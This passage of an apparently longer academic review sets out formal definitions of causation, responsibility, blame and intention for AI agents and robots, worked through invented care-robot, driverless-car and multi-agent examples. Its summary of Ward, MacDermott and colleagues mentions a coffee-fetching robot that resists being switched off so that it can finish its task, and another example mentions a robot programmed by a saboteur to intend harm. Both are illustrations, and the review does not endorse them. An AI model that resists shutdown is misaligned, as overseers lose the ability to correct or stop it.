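- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, we set the variable for her throw to "no throw" and recalculate everything that depends on it. Chockler and Halpern use a definition of actual cause that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on the event when we hold certain other variables at suitable values. Here we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause of the bottle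 breaking.

Billy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking. It makes a difference only if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw. A further condition in the definition rules out this supposition, because Billy's rock would then hit the bottle and break it, which never happened.

Someone who heard the bottle break but didn't see which rock hit it might use a simpler model, in which the bottle shatters if either child throws. In that model, both throws are causes. The observer's limited view therefore changes which throws count as causes, even before we consider what the children knew.

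### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other facts that would make the outcome depend on the act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote is decisive. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, 1–0 or 100–99, each winning voter has a degree of 1, although the 100 winners might feel that they shared the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

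The degree of responsibility also depends on which changes the modeller allows. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may keep Billy's miss fixed while removing her throw. But that means imagining that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If we exclude this as unreasonable, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, which is one change, so her degree falls to 1/2.

These figures take all the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes account of what the agent knew. It is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting:

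degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that his rifle held blanks, his degree of blame would have been 0. Examining the rifles afterwards would show who killed the prisoner, but it wouldn't change how much blame each marksman deserved for firing.

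The degree of blame can change when it is calculated using what the agent learns later. In another of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his corn, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anyone is ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will give Glenn a cold he would otherwise have avoided. Once Glenn has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is one in three, since 20 of every 30 people who catch a cold after spraying would have caught one anyway. If a cold costs Glenn $300, the expected cost to him of Joe's spraying is $30 before anyone is ill and $100 once he has a cold. The $30 figure is the better guide to whether Joe should have sprayed, and the $100 figure is the better guide to how much he might owe.

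### The cost of doing better

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame leaves out what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob for doing nothing, even though Tom's survival depended on his choice.

The example comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They compare what the agent did, a, with each alternative, a′:

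blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = [Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′)] × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The first factor is 0 if the alternative was at least as likely to lead to harm as the action taken, and the second is 1 if the alternative cost no more. The judge chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost counts as an excuse. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

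In an invented example, a care robot is about to lift a resident from her chair and take her to dinner. It estimates a 0.3 probability of bruising her if it lifts her straight away. Asking first where she is sore would lower the probability to 0.05, but the delay has a cost of 2. Leaving her in the chair would remove the risk, but she would miss dinner, at a cost of 9. The judge sets N at 10. The robot lifts her without asking.

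| Alternative | Reduction in the probability of a bruise | Cost factor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 | (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Leave her in the chair | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1 | 0.03 |

The robot is blameworthy to degree 0.2 for not asking. If it should have known that the risk of lifting her straight away was 0.6, and asking would still have reduced that risk to 0.05, its degree of blameworthiness is (0.6 − 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.44.

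The 0.2 is the same whether or not the resident gets a bruise, because the formula uses only what the robot could expect beforehand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility. They cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also considered what the act caused when judging how much to punish.

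An act can be permissible and still have a positive degree of blame. For example, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy, in this sense, for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might call this person responsible rather than blameworthy.

### Intention and what the agent valued

The degree of blameworthiness also does not show whether the robot was trying to bruise the resident. To define this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what the agent would have preferred if its action had made no difference to the outcome in question. Their test has three steps:

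1. Take some set of outcomes, such as whether the resident gets to dinner.
2. Suppose that these would turn out just as they do under the chosen action, even if the agent did something else.
3. Check whether one of the alternatives would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, and if no smaller set of outcomes would have been enough, the agent intends to affect everything in the set.

The third step uses the agent's utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. Suppose the care robot gives dinner a value of 9 and a bruise a value of −5. Lifting her straight away is worth 9 − 0.3 × 5 = 7.5 on average, asking first is worth 6.75, and leaving her in the chair is worth 0. If she were going to get to dinner anyway, leaving her in the chair would be worth 9, and the robot would have no reason to lift her. It therefore intends to get her to dinner. If the risk of a bruise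 were the same whatever it did, it would still prefer to lift her straight away, so the bruise is a side effect.

Suppose a saboteur has programmed a robot to give bruises a value of 10 and dinner a value of 0. Lifting her is then worth 3 and leaving her is worth 0. If she had the same chance of a bruise either way, leaving her would also be worth 3, so this robot intends to affect whether she gets a bruise. An observer could see both robots lift her, find the same 0.3 chance of a bruise in their memories, and still be unable to tell which one meant to hurt her.

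Utilities also determine which result the agent hoped for. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, she did not intend the death, because survival was the result she valued most among those she thought possible.

What the first robot intended depends on which alternatives the judge considers. If the judge compares its action only with leaving the resident in her chair, the robot intended to get her to dinner. If the judge also considers asking first, the robot intended to avoid the delay as well, because it would have asked if asking had taken no time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the choice that society regards as the moral one. This seems right here, since someone who complains about the bruise will want to know that the robot was saving time.

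Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on the choice of variables in the model. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if it has a single variable for both, that person intends his death. Two judges could therefore agree on all the facts and disagree about the intention because they chose different variables.

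Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that on this definition an agent can intend to bring about something that it doesn't believe it can influence. In their definition, an agent that chooses one action over another intends to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. An agent can also intend the steps needed to reach its goal. For example, if a robot fetching coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off, it intends to stay on.

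One version of the definition uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, and another uses only how its behaviour would adapt to changes in its surroundings. The two provably agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. But a real robot may adapt badly. If it kept lifting residents who could get to dinner by themselves, a tester might conclude that getting them to dinner was not its aim, when it had failed to notice that they could walk.

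### Harm that would have happened anyway

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) defines responsibility for an outcome, which he considers weaker than blame and a precondition for it. To be responsible, an agent must have had control over its action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that it could avoid responsibility by acting differently. Beckers takes an AI system to have control whenever its program is running correctly. He argues that earlier definitions get both the causal and the epistemic condition wrong.

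Beckers's main objection to Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause is a case in which one man loads a gun for a second, who doesn't fire it, and a third man shoots a prisoner. The third man would have held back if the second had fired. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, loading the unused gun is part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if the second man had fired an empty gun. Beckers finds this absurd. On his own definition, an act is a cause only if it is linked to the outcome by a chain in which each step was a necessary part of conditions that together guaranteed the next, and if another act was available that would not have led to the outcome along that chain or any part of it. Loading the gun is not a cause on this definition, because nobody fired the gun and so no such chain links loading it to the death.

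For the epistemic condition, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed that an agent is responsible only if it failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers gives a counterexample in which a bomb has two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first switch, which is enough to set off the bomb. He turns on the second, which makes the explosion certain. His act has a 40% chance of being a cause, because the partner's switch may set off the bomb without him. Leaving his switch off would have had a 60% chance of being a cause, because the bomb is wired so that this would have helped to set off one of the detonators if the partner had acted. The assassin chose the act less likely to cause the explosion, so he is not responsible by Braham and van Hees's condition, even though he knowingly raised the probability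 of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach gives the right answer about the bomb because it uses the probability of the outcome itself. But Beckers argues that it fails when an agent is certain that the harm will happen anyway. If all ten members of a firing squad have live bullets and each is sure that the others will shoot, none of them makes the death more likely, so under this approach nobody is responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a voter who is certain that the army will install his candidate whatever happens, though they doubt that anyone could reasonably be certain of this.

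Beckers combines the two approaches. An agent that caused an outcome is responsible for it if some alternative, by the agent's own probabilities,

- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Suppose a robot is certain that a vase is about to slide off a tilting shelf, and knocks it off first. Its degree of blameworthiness for the broken vase is 0, because the vase would have broken anyway. On Beckers's definition the robot is still responsible, since it could have left the vase alone and not been the cause. He also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times the increase in the probability of causing it. The robot's degree of responsibility for the vase is then α, a weight that Beckers leaves for others to set.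 A low α seems reasonable for the vase, but it would also give each member of the firing squad a low degree of responsibility.

### Whose probabilities

Beckers puts the agent's own probabilities into his definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the judge to put in others, because an agent's own estimate can be too generous to it. A driver who has had several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely. A doctor may believe a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it. In the doctor's case they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. (This is the formal counterpart of culpable ignorance.)

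The 2025 paper *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* distinguishes an approach to liability based on intention and culpability, which requires actual knowledge of the facts, from one based on risk and negligence, which depends on what consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

For the care robot, "epistemic state" could mean at least three things. It could mean the estimate stored in the robot's memory, which puts the risk at 0.3. It could mean what the robot's recordings support. Its camera recorded the resident wincing as she moved, and software that interpreted this correctly would have put the risk at 0.6. It could also include what other people know. A nurse knows that the resident started taking blood thinners that morning, and would put the risk at 0.9. If asking first would have reduced the risk to 0.05 in every case, the robot's degree of blameworthiness would be 0.2,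 0.44 or 0.68, respectively.

Judging the robot by the 0.68 figure is unfair if nobody gave it access to her prescriptions. The figure is 0.2 if the judge goes by the robot's beliefs and 0.44 if the judge goes by its evidence. It would be a mistake to assign the 0.24 difference to the programmer whose software missed the wince. The programmer made a different choice at a different time, with her own alternatives and information, so the judge would have to apply the formula to that choice separately.

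Judging a robot only by its stored probability of harm can also excuse it for knowing very little. If its designers left bruises out of its model of the world, it has no estimate of the risk of bruising someone. A judge who treated the missing estimate as a probability of 0 would find the robot blameless, however roughly it handled people.

Costs raise the same problem, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate them from the agent's utilities. If the designer had set the cost of the delay too high, as with the penalty for testing in the drug case, the robot's bad values would excuse it. With a cost of 9 instead of 2, the robot's blameworthiness relative to asking would be only 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. A judge can avoid this by using the costs that a reasonable person would assign, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect considerable disagreement about a reasonable person's probabilities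 and utilities.

They also doubt that agents "have" complete probabilities and utilities. A robot built on a POMDP does store probabilities and rewards, at least for the states its designers included, but a robot with a learned controller may store nothing that engineers can read as probabilities or rewards. Engineers could try to infer them from the robot's behaviour, but many combinations will fit. A robot that puts the risk of a bruise at 0.3 and gives a bruise a value of −5 will make the same choices as one that puts the risk at 0.03 and gives a bruise a value of −50. The first estimates the risk correctly but gives a bruise little weight, whereas the second underestimates the risk but gives a bruise much more weight. If asking first would cut each robot's estimate of the risk by two thirds, the first robot's blameworthiness by its own probabilities is 0.2 and the second's is 0.02.

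### When the judge does not know what the robot knew

Even a judge who has decided to use the robot's own information may be unable to find out what it was. As an illustration, imagine that a robot pushing a bed round a corner hits a visitor, and its log for that minute is missing. From the position of its sensors, an investigator puts the chance that it had detected the visitor at 60%. If it had, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.8. If it hadn't, the figure is 0.1, because it could have slowed down at a blind corner. The average is

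0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Neither possibility makes 0.52 the correct verdict. The robot was either much more blameworthy than that or much less.

We can object to this average even though the degree of blame is itself an average over what the agent thought possible. The robot had to choose under its own uncertainty, so that uncertainty is part of what we are judging. The investigator's uncertainty arose after the collision, so it could not have affected what the robot did. If someone finds the missing log, the verdict should move to 0.8 or 0.1, although nothing about the robot's choice has changed.

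Averaging makes sense when only the total matters. An insurer with 100 such collisions can expect about 60 robots with blame of 0.8 and 40 with blame of 0.1, so charging each at 0.52 gives the right total. But as a judgement of an individual robot, 0.52 is too harsh for the 40 and too lenient for the 60. It also hides the 60% chance of serious fault and the 40% chance of minor fault, which a judge could easily report.

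A judge could instead presume in the robot's favour. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) formalises this for a judge who doesn't know exactly which policies the agents were following. The judge works out each agent's blame under every policy that fits the evidence and assigns the lowest figure. The paper calls this requirement "Blackstone consistency", after the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The robot with the missing log would get 0.1. This approach protects agents from excessive blame but assigns too little in total. The case for it is strongest when a verdict brings punishment, and weaker when the only consequence is that an engineer inspects the robot. The approach also gives a careless manufacturer a reason to keep poor logs.

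The remaining option is to suspend judgement and look for more evidence. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, build this into a test of whether a driverless car that hit a pedestrian meant to. The judge knows the car's policy but not its beliefs. A computer calculates the probability of a collision under that policy (P), under the policy most likely to cause one (Pmax) and under the policy least likely to (Pmin). The intention quotient is

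(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

If the safest driving would have led to a collision 10% of the time, the most dangerous driving 90% and the car's own driving 70%, the quotient is 0.75. The difference between Pmax and Pmin, here 0.8, is the scope of agency, which measures how much the car could have affected the result. If the scope of agency is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. In all other cases, they conclude that there is not enough evidence.

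In their simulated accident, a parked truck blocked the car's view of the crossing and the road was slippery. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome. They therefore simulated similar situations, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. After 21 situations, including the original, the quotient was 0.86 and the scope of agency was 0.52, which was enough to find intention. A second car had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 situations, which was evidence that it had not meant to hit anyone. A third car's quotient was still 0.53 after 100 situations.

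More simulations probably wouldn't have settled the third case, because the quotient seemed to be converging on that value. The judge had learned how the car behaved but still couldn't reach a verdict without a decision about where to put the thresholds. Until someone makes that decision, the car's operator can limit its speed near crossings.

A high quotient can also have an innocent explanation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which restates the method, warns of this for values calculated at a single moment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they don't know what the car believed. A car that repeatedly fails to detect pedestrians may drive at them much as a car aiming for them would. The judge would need the car's log or a test of its sensors to tell the two apart.

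## Responsibility among several agents who each see only part

When two driverless cars collide at a junction, each has acted on its own sensor readings without knowing what the other had detected. Similarly, when a hospital scanner identifies a drug, a robot carries it and a nurse gives it to a patient, each has only part of the information. To divide responsibility among the agents involved, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. That depends on how the others would have reacted, which depends on what they could see.

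### Replaying a run with one action changed

Gasparini and colleagues used a decentralised POMDP for their harbour patrol. In this kind of model, each agent gets its own observations of a shared world, and the world's next state depends on all the agents' actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues give each agent an information state, which holds whatever the agent uses to decide, and a policy, which sets the probability of each action in each information state. The robot's information state might include the scanner reading, and the nurse's might include what the doctor told her an hour ago.

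To find out what would have happened on one particular occasion, they turn this process into a structural causal model. They replace every probability with a fixed equation and a noise variable, which stands for chance:

- the state depends on the previous state, everyone's previous actions and noise;
- the observations depend on the state and noise;
- an agent's information state depends on its previous information state, its last action, its new observation and noise;
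- its action depends on its information state and noise.

Once all the noise values are fixed, the equations produce exactly one sequence of events. An investigator can then replay a run in three steps:

1. Keep the noise values from the actual run.
2. Replace one agent's action at one moment with a different action.
3. Recalculate everything that follows.

In the replay, the other agents keep their policies but respond to what they would now observe. If the robot leaves the sedative on the shelf, the nurse finds no box at the bedside and may ring the pharmacy, which she had no reason to do in the actual run.

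### The assassin and the bodyguard

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two stories about poisoning to show that an agent's information affects which actions count as causes. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first chance, and his policy is to poison it at the second only if the water is still clean. The victim drinks the water and dies.

The simplest test of causation identifies the smallest set of actions that would have saved the victim if they had been different. Changing only the first action isn't enough, because the assassin would then find clean water at his second chance and poison it. The smallest set therefore contains both of his actions, poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second time. But leaving the water alone is an odd thing to count as part of the cause of death, since he did so only because he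 had already poisoned it.

To exclude such results, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose Counterfactual Eligibility. Under this property, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state when choosing it is the same in the actual run and in the replay that prevents the outcome. In the replay, the assassin knows at his second chance that the water is clean, whereas in the actual run he knew it was poisoned. His second action is therefore a contingency, a condition we set to test the cause, and only the first poisoning is a cause.

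In the second story, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine. The assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The latest version of Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that the assassin poisoned the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin chose the wine because he saw the antidote go into the water. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

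A second property, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, excludes the bodyguard's choice as a cause. It requires that no smaller part of a cause and its contingency, taken together, would be enough to change the outcome. Here the two together are the bodyguard's choice and the assassin's, and changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

Now suppose that the assassin could not see the bodyguard and would have poisoned the wine whatever the bodyguard did. The bodyguard's choice was then a cause of the death, because changing it alone would have saved the victim, but a bodyguard who had to guess may not deserve blame. A detective who finds antidote in the water and poison in the wine can't tell these cases apart without finding out whether the assassin could see the table.

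Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that has both properties. It starts with a smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. The actions that the agents would have chosen with the same information are the cause, and the others are the contingency.

They also change how to calculate the degree of responsibility. Applied to agents, Chockler and Halpern's approach divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the number of its actions in the cause and contingency combined. The assassin who would have tried again therefore has a degree of 1/2, while one who would have given up after the first attempt has a degree of 1, which makes the more determined killer less responsible. In the new version, an agent's own contingencies don't count, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

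### How much the definition matters

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions in simulations of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two programmed agents played as a team against two opponents. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and looked for the actions that caused each failure.

With six cards each, the two agents took 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted as parts of causes two or more actions that Counterfactual Eligibility would treat as contingencies, and the simplest test did so for three or more. After correcting for breaches of the two properties, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula for responsibility. These maximums don't describe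 a typical game, and someone who rejects the properties wouldn't regard the changes as corrections.

Different formulas divided responsibility differently even when the definition of cause stayed the same. One game with five cards each ended 0–0, and 19 smallest sets of changes would have won it. As the formulas included more alternative actions and contingencies, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. An engineer deciding which of two robots to repair could get a different answer from each formula.

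### What the record cannot settle

These calculations require the investigator to know the equations, the noise values and the agents' policies. The noise is a particular problem because different equations can fit the same data but give different replays.

Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot facing an obstacle can brake or swerve, and that records show a collision half the time whichever it does. Today it braked and collided. In one model that fits the records, the floor is slippery half the time and the robot then collides whatever it does, so swerving would not have helped and the robot's degree of responsibility is 0. In another, half the loads make only braking fail and the other half make only swerving fail, so swerving would certainly have worked and the degree is 1. More collision statistics would not show which model is correct, because each trial shows the result of only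 one action. Someone would have to inspect the floor and the loads.

When the replay is not identifiable, meaning that the data allow more than one answer, researchers have to add an assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of models in which the result changes only to one that the new action made relatively more likely. In the warehouse, this assumption favours the first model, because swerving was no safer than braking. The convention is reasonable, but it would be the reason for clearing the robot here, rather than the evidence.

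Even with a known model, checking every combination of changed actions takes too long for all but small problems. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the work with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. The program builds a set of changes by choosing a moment, an agent and a different action, then adding another change if necessary. Once a set changes the outcome, the program skips every larger set that contains it, because a larger set could not be minimal. It also searches more often where earlier changes gave an agent a high degree of responsibility or brought the team closer to winning.

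In a version of the card game Euchre where each player has ten cards, an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion simulated steps. The new method found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000 steps.

When the noise values were unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic drew ten sets of values that fitted the observed game, calculated the agents' degrees of responsibility for each set and averaged them. In more than 75% of runs, both agents' degrees were within 0.25 of the correct value. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and faster computers would not remove all of the error, because the record of a game may contain too little information about the noise. Like the 0.52 for the robot with the missing log, the average may also match none of the possible verdicts.

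### Knowing how to prevent an outcome

Some logicians ask whether anyone could have prevented the outcome, rather than how responsible each agent was. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle, discussed by Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They interpret this strictly, requiring that the agent at some point had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did.

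One of Naumov and Tao's examples is a nuclear missile that launches only if two officers turn their keys at the same moment. If the president orders a launch and both officers turn their keys, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If neither officer turns a key after the order, nobody is responsible for the failure, since neither could have guaranteed a launch alone. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning an outcome for which no single agent meets their formal definition of responsibility, even if every agent is fully capable of bearing it.

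The strict interpretation is too harsh when information is hidden. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. However Alice arranges them, Bob could have avoided the result by picking the other straw, so under the strict interpretation he is responsible for it. That seems wrong, because he couldn't tell which to pick.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues in 2019, and Naumov and Tao in 2020, therefore added that the agent must know which strategy would work. Bob is then not responsible, and neither is Alice, who knows where the long straw is but can't control which straw he takes. Together they have the knowledge and the power to determine the result, but neither has both. The same gap could arise in a hospital if one robot can read drug labels, another can reach the bottles, and the two can't communicate.

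"Knowing which strategy would work" is hard to define. Logicians usually require an action that works in all the situations the agent can't tell apart. Naumov and Tao show with a single agent that this is too strict if the agent can forget. In a hospital version of their example, a robot has to take medicine to the fourth floor, but a fault erases its record of which lift button it pressed. Every corridor on the fourth floor leads to the right ward, but none on the third does. When the robot leaves the lift, it can't tell which floor it is on, and no move would work on both. By the usual definition, it therefore never knew how to deliver the medicine.

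But in the lift, before the fault, the robot knew that pressing "four" would be enough, because it could not go wrong afterwards, so it should count as responsible for the missed delivery if it pressed "three" instead. Naumov and Tao therefore add a clause that an agent need not know what to do when every available action still leads to success. The clause is unnecessary for an agent with perfect memory, but some procedures require people to disregard what they know, as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a piece of evidence.

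### When the formal gap can be closed

Naumov and Tao consider decisions with two possible results, made by a group that always knows what has happened so far. They prove that there is no responsibility gap if and only if every possible course of the decision includes a point at which one agent could secure either result alone. They call this an elected dictatorship. For example, a dean may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. If she passes it on, no committee member can secure either result alone, but the dean is responsible for whatever they decide, because she could have decided the opposite.

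With hidden information, there is no responsibility gap if every course of the decision includes a point at which some agent *knows* how to secure either result. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Naumov and Tao prove that a weaker condition is necessary. At some point, some agent must know how to secure one result and have a way to secure the other, even if it doesn't know that way.

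A variant of the straw example shows why the weaker condition isn't sufficient. Suppose that Bob wins the seat if he draws the long straw, but he can also give up and let Alice have it. He knows how to lose. He also has a way to win, but he doesn't know which straw it is. If he wins, he is responsible, since he could have given up. If he loses, even by giving up, nobody is responsible, because neither he nor Alice knew a sure way for him to win.

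These results don't extend to decisions with three possible outcomes, where an agent that can block any one outcome but can't secure any of them can close the gap without being a dictator. For two-way decisions, a hospital that wanted no formal gaps would have to give some person or machine the power to overrule everyone else, and enough information to use it. The hospital might reasonably prefer to keep requiring two people's approval for dangerous drugs and accept that nobody is individually responsible when they fail to approve one.

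### Responsibility for a gap

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, look for someone who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for an outcome. In their example, two factories beside a river each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms would kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump, and factory B sees what A did before deciding. If only B dumps, it is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, nobody is responsible in the strict sense, because A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, since B might have dumped anyway, and B can no longer save them.

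However, A could have made sure that someone would be responsible if the fish died, by holding back and leaving the decision to B. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible for the death. With a third factory there can be a gap at this level too, so they define a third order in the same way, and so on. They prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and something forbidden happens, at least one of them is responsible at some order up to n.

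The usual alternative is to hold the smallest group that could have prevented the harm jointly responsible. Suppose there are three such factories, and A holds back but B and then C dump. The group approach would blame B and C together. Jiang and Naumov prefer to single out B, the only one with second-order responsibility, so that B and C can't each blame the other. But C dumped enough to kill the fish on its own, and a definition that clears C because the fish were already doomed may overlook conduct we want to blame.

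In their model, every agent knows what the earlier ones did. If the two factories instead decide at the same moment, B is no longer responsible even when it alone dumps, since it couldn't have known that A would hold back. The same applies to robots that act in turn but can't see one another's actions. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d leaves no gap is also computationally hard. The problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which means that it can require checking 2d + 1 alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is a choice".

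### Dividing responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Guarantees are rare on an icy road, so Mu and Najib (2026) use probabilities instead in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, two driverless cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time and car 2 60% of the time.

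| What the cars do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both brake | 0.12 |
| Only car 2 brakes | 0.60 |
| Only car 1 brakes | 0.20 |
| Neither brakes | 1.00 |

Mu and Najib divide the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Each car's share is the average amount it adds to the chance of a crash by switching from braking to not braking, taken over every order in which the cars could switch. Car 1 adds 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it switches first and 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 if it switches second, so its share is 0.64. By the same method, car 2's share is 0.24. The shares total 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked. Car 1 has the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop.

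This method avoids the all-or-nothing verdicts of the strict definition, but it doesn't account for what each car knew, because each car's strategy depends on the full state of the world. If a snowbank had hidden car 2 from car 1, car 1's share would still be 0.64. That figure measures how much difference car 1's choice made, so a judge would need a separate estimate of what the car could detect before blaming it. The calculation also covers every possible group of agents, and 20 cars can form about a million groups.

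### A claimed impossibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that responsibility sometimes can't be divided among individuals at all. Their theorem concerns people and AI agents in a feedback loop, where each one's output eventually affects its own later input. They set four conditions for a legitimate division:

- an agent gets a share only if its action affected the outcome;
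- its share is no larger than the probability it could have given the outcome beforehand, knowing its own action;
- at least one agent's share is above some minimum;
- the shares add up to 1.

One proposal measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what people would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Under this proposal, if the least autonomous AI agent in the loop scores Λ, nobody in the loop can give some outcomes a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of three agents with a Λ of 0.7, each agent's share of the responsibility for such an outcome is therefore at most 0.3. The shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If the smallest such loop has n agents, the shares cannot add up to 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n.

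The arithmetic is correct, but the second and fourth conditions can conflict even without AI agents or feedback loops. Suppose a man fires a gun through a closed door, thinking there is a 5% chance that someone is behind it, and kills a visitor. His share can be at most 0.05, although nobody else caused the death. The conditions therefore conflict for almost any unlikely harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but their argument assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false in the gunman's case.

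The fourth condition also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided among people. Chockler and Halpern don't require this, since every winning voter in a close election can have a degree of responsibility of 1. Without the condition, the missing tenth is no longer a problem.

The limit of 1 − Λ is doubtful too. In their proof sketch, Tibebu and Shemtaga infer how probable an agent can consider an outcome from how much it can learn about that outcome, but these are different things. A trader who can't observe a trading program's beliefs may still be 95% sure of a loss if that kind of trade nearly always loses money.

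They add that no amount of transparency or auditing can help while autonomy stays above the threshold. However, their measure of autonomy depends partly on how little can be inferred about the agent's beliefs from the supervisor's. If a hospital let its doctors see what an AI system had inferred about their patients, the system's autonomy score would fall, perhaps below the threshold. The claim is true mainly because of how they define autonomy, and it is no reason for the hospital to keep the doctors uninformed.

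Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if a whole group can count as having caused the outcome. Courts already recognise shared causes. When several defendants cause an indivisible harm, each can be liable for all of it.

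## Who answers when the robot's conduct cannot be foreseen or reconstructed

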